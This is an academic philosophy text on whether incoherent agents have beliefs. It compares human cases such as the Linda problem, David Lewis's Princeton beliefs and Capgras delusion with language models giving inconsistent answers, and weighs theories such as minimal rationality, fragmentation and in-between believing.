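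### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an imaginary woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, bright and outspoken, and as a philosophy student she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description can't be more probable than the first, yet 85 per cent of the students chose the second.

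Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They wondered whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so they tried several other versions of the question.

| Task | Who took part | Share who made the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable description | 142 students | 85% |
| Rate how likely each description is | 119 students | 82% |
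| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" as the simpler description | 75 students | 57% |
| Choose which description to bet on, to win $10 | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate how likely each description is | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

Tversky and Kahneman think the students judged how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group and gave that as their answer about probability. When the researchers showed 58 students an argument for each answer, 65 per cent found the argument from resemblance more convincing than the correct one.

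Expertise in the subject didn't help either. Doctors ranked, by probability, the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in her lung might have. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition and partial paralysis is very unusual, but most doctors ranked the two together as more probable than partial paralysis alone. Over five such problems, an average of 91 per cent made the mistake. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted another group of doctors with their own answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended the answers.

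Critics of these experiments think many people were answering a different question from the one asked. In conversation, "probable" can mean something like "plausible", and it is plausible that Linda is a feminist. People make the mistake much less often when the question is about numbers, such as how many of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had noticed this too, and thought that counting made it easier to see that one group contains the other. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that the mistake was less common when people could earn a little money for the right answer, and rarer still when they could discuss the question with one or two others.

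The ambiguity of "probable" can't be the whole explanation, because the word doesn't appear in the betting version. But the critics have shown that how often people make the mistake depends heavily on how the question is asked. Tversky and Kahneman's own figures also show an effect of wording. On a scale from 1 to 9, one group of students gave "bank teller" an average rating of 3.3. Another group gave "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" an average of 3.9, although the two descriptions apply to the same women.

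So people can break two of the milder standards of coherence, one about paraphrases and one about what follows from a single claim. But it would be absurd to conclude that the students had no opinions about Linda. At most, we could say that some of their answers were a poor guide to those opinions, as one student suggested by explaining, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

### A street and a railway

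In *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis reports an inconsistency in his own beliefs about Princeton, where he worked. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. These beliefs couldn't all be true, because a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south are at least 50 degrees apart.

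David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis was a distinguished logician, yet he had missed a conflict among only three beliefs. When he noticed it, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest, but he did not doubt that he had held all three beliefs before then.

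In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how Lewis might have behaved. When someone asks him which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the railway are parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to get to the other. These habits make sense if he believes that the street runs east-west, that the railway runs north-south, and that the two are parallel, so we have good reason to attribute all three beliefs to him.

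### People who say one thing and do another

A visitor to the Grand Canyon walks out on a glass bridge. She says sincerely that it will hold her, but she trembles, sweats and hurries to get off. In another case, Ben hears that roadworks have closed the bridge he takes to work. He tells anyone who asks that he will take the long way round, then sets off on his usual route without leaving extra time.

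According to intellectualism, these people believe only what they sincerely say or consciously judge. One argument for this view relies on Stich's idea that beliefs can combine with many other beliefs in inference. If only the states behind our statements and conscious judgments can combine this way, then whatever sends Ben towards the bridge isn't a belief.

Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, replies that spoken and unspoken states both meet this criterion imperfectly. He distinguishes strong integration, which requires that a belief can combine with all of a person's other beliefs, from weak integration, which requires only that it can combine with enough of them.

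Strong integration is too demanding even for the beliefs we can state. Someone who can't think of a four-letter English word ending in "eny" can usually spell "deny" when asked. She may also be able to think of "many", "tiny" and "pony", and to spell "puny". She has the information she needs to infer that a four-letter word can end in any of the five vowels followed by "ny", but she can't make the inference. Similarly, a woman might find her way around Brussels using a mental picture of its streets, most of which she couldn't describe.

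Weak integration is more plausible, but many unspoken states satisfy it too. Marley-Payne describes a rally in which the tennis player Roger Federer keeps Rafael Nadal on one side of the court, switches to the other side, and finishes with a sharp angle when Nadal's return falls short. Federer draws on what he knows of Nadal's speed, his own abilities and the flight of the ball, too fast for conscious deliberation. Ben's driving also draws on other information. He takes his dry cleaning with him because the cleaner's is on the old route, and he will make a detour if he wants a bagel.

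Marley-Payne concludes that we should count any sufficiently sophisticated state that guides action as a belief, whether or not the person can put it into words. He argues convincingly that inference gives us no reason to favour speech over action. It is less clear that Ben believes the bridge is open. Ben may have believed all along that it was closed but not thought of it while he was driving, like the woman who walked to the closed museum. His plan to visit the dry cleaner's shows that he is using what he knows about the old route, but he could do that without having any view about the bridge at the time. If he also told a passenger that the bridge would be quicker, we would have better evidence of a second belief.

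*Believe It or Not: On Multiplying Classes of Belief-like States* (Thompson 2016) sets out three other ways to describe such people: we could call the person irrational, say that her mind is divided, or say that her words and her conduct come from two different kinds of state. Tamar Gendler takes the last option. She says the woman on the glass bridge has an "alief" that she is in danger, which is a state more primitive than belief. Thompson warns that we would have equally good reasons to add many more kinds of state. He thinks we can explain a good deal with distinctions we already have, such as that between beliefs a person is ready to state and beliefs that guide her without coming to mind.

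The same choice arises for a model that tells a user the museum is open on Mondays but leaves the museum out of her Monday plans, and neither option depends on the model being a machine. An intellectualist would look at what the model said, at least if it was sincere. Marley-Payne would also look at the plan, and if both the statement and the plan drew on enough other information, he could say that the model had contradictory beliefs.

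### Delusions that patients don't act on

Some people with delusions fall much further short of coherence. A man with Capgras delusion may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife, yet go on living with the supposed impostor and never search for his wife or call the police. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler noticed early in the twentieth century that patients who claimed to be kings or popes mostly did routine work.

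Some philosophers deny that these patients believe what they say. Gregory Currie has suggested that a patient may imagine something and mistake the imagining for a belief. This would help to explain why the patient doesn't act on it or fit it in with everything else he knows.

Lisa Bortolotti argues in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* that many ordinary beliefs don't meet this standard. People cling to prejudices and superstitions despite the evidence, don't reconcile them with their other beliefs, and don't always act on them. We still call these beliefs, so we shouldn't refuse to call a delusion a belief just because it has the same faults. Many patients do act on their delusions, and those who don't may lack the motivation because of their illness.

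Bortolotti's argument works well against anyone who relies on just one of these faults, but less well against someone who thinks that delusions combine all of them to an unusual degree. A superstitious man might admit that there is no evidence that 13 is unlucky, but still act on the belief by refusing to stay on the thirteenth floor. A man who calls his wife an impostor may ignore the evidence, have no idea where his real wife is, and still ask the impostor what she would like for dinner. If inference and action count towards belief, he has a weaker claim than the superstitious man to believe what he says, even if each of his failings also occurs in other people.

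### The parity argument

We can make an argument like Bortolotti's about machines:

1. People who fail a certain standard of coherence still have ordinary beliefs.
2. Meeting that standard is therefore not necessary for having beliefs.
3. A language model's failure to meet it therefore doesn't show that the model has no beliefs.

Schwitzgebel writes that real people are so far from consistent that "we should not insist on too high a bar" for machines.

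The argument is valid, but it only removes an objection to machine belief and gives us no reason to accept that machines have beliefs. A badly edited encyclopedia contradicts itself as people do, but it doesn't believe anything.

It also applies only to standards that people fail, such as full closure. We might still require a model to draw some obvious conclusions when they matter, because people normally do. For example, the students who answered the Linda problem incorrectly still knew where their next class was and got there on time.

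We might also treat coherence as evidence of belief without making it a condition for belief. A bank clerk asks a stranger for identification but not a regular customer, because the clerk knows less about the stranger. The requirements for being an account holder are the same for both. Similarly, we have a great deal of evidence that people have beliefs, apart from their answers to psychologists' questions. We have less such evidence about a chatbot, so we could reasonably want better test results from it even if what counts as belief is the same in both cases.

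If belief doesn't require full coherence, we need to know what it does require. Philosophers have given several answers, which we can compare by applying them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reply when asked which element is two places to the right of manganese. The model first answered iron, then worked out that it was cobalt, and never withdrew its first answer. Schwitzgebel found that its answers to this question varied. We can suppose that it usually answers "iron" when it responds immediately and "cobalt" when it first lists the elements by atomic number.

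### Some inferences and some repairs

Cherniak (1983) contrasts ideal rationality with minimal rationality, and argues that the structure of human memory matters to philosophers. For him, a believer must make some, but need not make all, of the feasible inferences that would be useful to her. If her beliefs become inconsistent, she must sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies. Johnston explains that Cherniak wants to avoid assuming that believers are ideally rational, but also wants to rule out believers who make no inferences at all.

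He uses an estimate about truth tables to show why complete consistency is too much to ask. A truth table lists every way a set of propositions could be true or false. Two independent propositions need four lines, ten need 1,024, and each further proposition doubles the number. To check whether a person's beliefs are consistent, we could look for a line on which all of them are true.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check about 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. The table for 138 independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer could not finish it in that time.

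A truth table is an especially slow way to check consistency, and modern programs use shortcuts to solve many much larger problems. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and people have far more than 138 beliefs. Cherniak's point applies equally to language models, because the imaginary machine in his example is faster than any real computer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could easily meet Cherniak's conditions. It drew a useful conclusion when it reached cobalt. It didn't remove the conflict with "iron", but Cherniak requires only that it remove some inconsistencies some of the time, and it may often do so elsewhere. Cherniak's account also fits the Linda experiments well, since the students missed an inference they could easily have made but made plenty of others.

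However, this shows only that the model can have beliefs, not what it believes about manganese. Cherniak's conditions apply to a believer's whole set of beliefs, so they allow the model to believe that the element is iron, that it is cobalt, or both. They are also vague about how many inferences count as "some". A pocket calculator might be said to make some inferences too, so we need the rest of a theory of belief to explain why it isn't a believer.

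### An atlas instead of a map

Lewis explained his inconsistency by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments. His belief about the street's direction belonged to one fragment and his belief about the railway's to another, while his belief that they were parallel belonged to both. Different fragments guided him in different situations. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so each could be coherent.

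Lewis also says which inferences we can rely on. On his account, something is true according to a person's beliefs as a whole if it is true according to at least one fragment. If each fragment is closed under entailment, whatever follows from a single belief is in the same fragment as that belief, so single-premise closure holds. But what follows from two beliefs together may not be in any fragment if the two are in different fragments. This is why Lewis never believed the contradictory claim that the street ran east–west, the railway ran north–south, and the two were parallel.

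Borrowing a metaphor from Seth Yalcin, Egan compares such a person's beliefs to an atlas. Lewis uses one map on Nassau Street and another on the train. Egan argues that it wouldn't help to put all three beliefs on one inconsistent map. Someone who navigated by a map like that might choose directions at random or give up, but Lewis behaves as if he had different pictures of Princeton in different places, each sensible.

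Which fragment of a person's beliefs is available can also depend on the question. Johnston describes an example from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo in which Jack can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 2h when asked who she is, but can't answer when asked who lives in apartment 2h. Elga and Rayo record what a person believes in an "access table", which lists the information available to that person in each kind of situation. Jack's table includes where Ogden lives under the first question but not under the second.

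Egan describes a woman who can't recall the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but agrees at once when someone suggests "Gretl". GPT-3 could describe Daphne Barrington as a film's director, but it could neither name the film's director nor recognize her name as the answer.

Egan argues that a fragmented mind can also be more sensible, because someone with unreliable ways of forming beliefs may do better to keep the resulting beliefs apart, where they can do less damage. If a language model had absorbed many false claims about medicine, for example, we would rather it used them only when writing fiction than applied them consistently.

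On a fragmentationist account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one belief about manganese that guides its quick answers and another that guides the answers it gives after listing the elements. This fits the pattern we imagined, but the actual reply is harder for the account to explain. Lewis's inconsistency lasted because he didn't bring the fragments together, whereas the model wrote "iron" and "cobalt" a few lines apart and still didn't withdraw either.

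A fragmentationist can allow two fragments to be active at once. Egan mentions a chess player who plays expertly while sincerely giving terrible advice to the people around him. Johnston argues that it can even be rational to reason with two inconsistent parts of one's beliefs at once. One of her examples of conflicting beliefs is a person who has resolved for the fourth time to stop smoking. His record gives him reason to think he will fail, but he also has reason to think he won't, because it is up to him. It is hard to see how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could benefit similarly from holding on to "iron".

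Fragmentation also explains the Linda experiments less well. If every fragment is coherent, none makes "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller". The students compared the two descriptions side by side, so they would have had to use a different fragment for each half of the comparison.

### Enough fragments to fit anything

If we can add as many fragments as we like, we can fit any behaviour. Suppose that when a model is asked whether a museum is open on Mondays, it says no if the question has an even number of letters and yes if the number is odd. We could attribute one belief to an even-letter fragment and the opposite belief to an odd-letter fragment, then add another fragment for any exception. Every answer would come from a coherent part of the model, but we would have learned only which answers it gave.

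Elga and Rayo recognise this danger. An access table explains something only if it picks out a pattern, and they warn that a table with very finely divided conditions could become a mere list of specific dispositions. Egan regards the choice of limits as an open and urgent question and mentions two approaches. Some philosophers require each fragment to correspond to something in how the mind stores information. Others keep the usual rules for interpreting people, so a set of fragments must make good sense of a person as well as fit her behaviour.

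Both approaches would rule out the even-letter fragment unless we found some real mechanism or good explanation behind it. Researchers could also require fragments to predict answers they hadn't yet seen. Lewis's two maps would pass this test, because if we knew where he was standing, we could predict his answers about places nobody had yet asked him about.

By the same test, Smolin and Wilder had no good reason to split a model's view of a patient into two, because adding a second hidden number didn't improve their predictions.

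It is also unclear how many fragments one believer can have. Egan notes that if memory and conduct were divided sharply enough, we might say there was more than one agent, or no lasting agent at all. Someone who posits a separate believer for each conversation with a chatbot has already made this kind of division.

### Somewhere in between

Schwitzgebel thinks we don't have to decide whether Ben believes that the bridge is closed. Believing something means having a whole pattern of dispositions, and Ben has only part of it. He says the bridge is closed and plans the long way round when he thinks about it, but he doesn't drive accordingly. This makes him an in-between case, like someone who is sociable at work but shy at parties and so isn't clearly an extravert or an introvert.

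If there is no further fact about whether Ben believes it, describing all his dispositions leaves nothing out. Likewise, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is disposed to say "cobalt" after listing the elements and "iron" when it answers straight away, so it neither clearly believes nor clearly fails to believe that the element is cobalt.

Schwitzgebel's account avoids forcing a yes or no on cases where neither seems right, but it explains less than fragmentation does. Saying that Ben was in between doesn't tell us why he turned towards the bridge that morning, whereas saying that one part of his mind hadn't taken in the news at least suggests a cause. Schwitzgebel could add detail by describing when each disposition shows itself, but he would then be answering many of the same questions as a fragmentationist. Egan suggests for this reason that the two accounts may not be as different as they look.

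Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experience towards belief, so he thinks that a machine without it could be at best an in-between believer. This would be true even of a model that never contradicted itself. Ben is in between because some of his behaviour doesn't fit the belief, whereas this model would lack the experiences that go with the behaviour. Making it more coherent wouldn't change that, which is one reason to discuss coherence in terms of belief*.

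### Good enough for the purpose

We could instead ask whether calling something a belief is good enough for our purposes, as Schwitzgebel recommends for belief*. A teacher who always has the model list the elements can expect it to reach "cobalt", so she may find it useful to say that the model has the relevant belief*. A quiz contestant who needs an instant answer would be better off thinking that it doesn't. In 2025, Schwitzgebel himself judged that the model probably had no belief* about where these elements were.

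The same approach works for people. Ben's manager can say that he believes the bridge is closed if she wants to predict what he will tell a customer about the roadworks, but that description will mislead her about when he will arrive. The approach treats people and machines alike as long as the purpose is the same.

| | Ben and the closed bridge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cobalt |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal rationality | He is a believer, and could believe both that it is closed and that it is open | It can be a believer, and could believe both "cobalt" and "iron" |
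| Fragmentation | He believes it is closed when he talks, but not when he drives | It believes "cobalt" after listing the elements, and "iron" when it answers straight away |
| In-between believing | He neither clearly believes nor clearly fails to believe that it is closed | It neither clearly believes nor clearly fails to believe "cobalt" |
| Good enough for the purpose | Yes, for predicting what he will say; no, for predicting his route | Yes, for a teacher who has it list the elements; no, for a quiz contestant |

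The drawback is that people sometimes want to know what someone really thinks, not just which description is most useful. If Ben's insurers asked whether he had known that the bridge was closed, it would not be an adequate answer to say that it depended on what they wanted to predict. It would be fairer to say that he knew and forgot.

### The same number of mistakes

The parity argument may make people and models seem more alike than they are. Two museum guides might each answer 100 questions about opening hours and get ten wrong. The first guide's mistakes are all about one museum, which changed its closing day without her noticing. The second guide's mistakes are scattered, and when we reword the questions slightly, he gets a different ten wrong.

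Both guides are right 90 per cent of the time. But a single false belief explains the first guide's mistakes, and we know how her answers will change if someone corrects it. We can't say what the second guide believes about any of the museums he wavers over. So the two guides don't have an equal claim to beliefs on those questions, even though their error rates are the same.

A critic of machine belief could say that people are usually like the first guide and models like the second. Lewis's inconsistency was limited to a small part of Princeton, and we could tell from where he was standing which picture he would use. People made mistakes about Linda because of how much she resembled a feminist. The doctors recognised their mistake once someone pointed it out. If a model changes its answer because a user writes "shut" instead of "closed", we may have no similar explanation.

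This is the best objection to treating people and models alike, because it allows that people are incoherent. It requires only that their lapses leave enough of a pattern for us to say what they believe. Most accounts that tolerate incoherence need such a pattern too. A fragmentationist needs fragments that do more than list a model's answers, and someone who attributes beliefs for a purpose needs the attribution to predict something.

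But human answers also depend on wording. The students gave different ratings to two descriptions of the same women, and many people can spell "deny" but can't think of a word ending in "eny". So the objection to models has to be that in people we can explain the effect better, or that it is smaller or less widespread.

Some models' lapses also have an explanation, such as the weaker models' reluctance to bet in Smolin and Wilder's tests, or GPT-3's failure to name the director of a film. These lapses are more like the first guide's mistakes than the second's. It is harder to say what a model believed when one of Wu and colleagues' irrelevant sentences changed its answer.

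The objection may therefore apply to some models and subjects but not to others. Researchers could test it by asking people and models the same questions in the same pairs of wordings, and then trying to predict which new pairs would produce different answers. If they could predict this for the people but not for a model, even though both changed their answers equally often, the critic would be right to treat the model's lapses as stronger evidence against belief. If they could predict the model's changes just as well, its sensitivity to wording would be no better a reason to deny that it had beliefs than the students' sensitivity is to deny that they do.

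Even then, the model might fall short in several other ways at once. Like the man who says that his wife is an impostor, it could match some ordinary believer on each failing and still do worse overall than any of them. A fair comparison would therefore test the same person, or the same model, in many ways, rather than find one group of people who misjudge probabilities, another who forget what they know, and a third who don't act on what they say.
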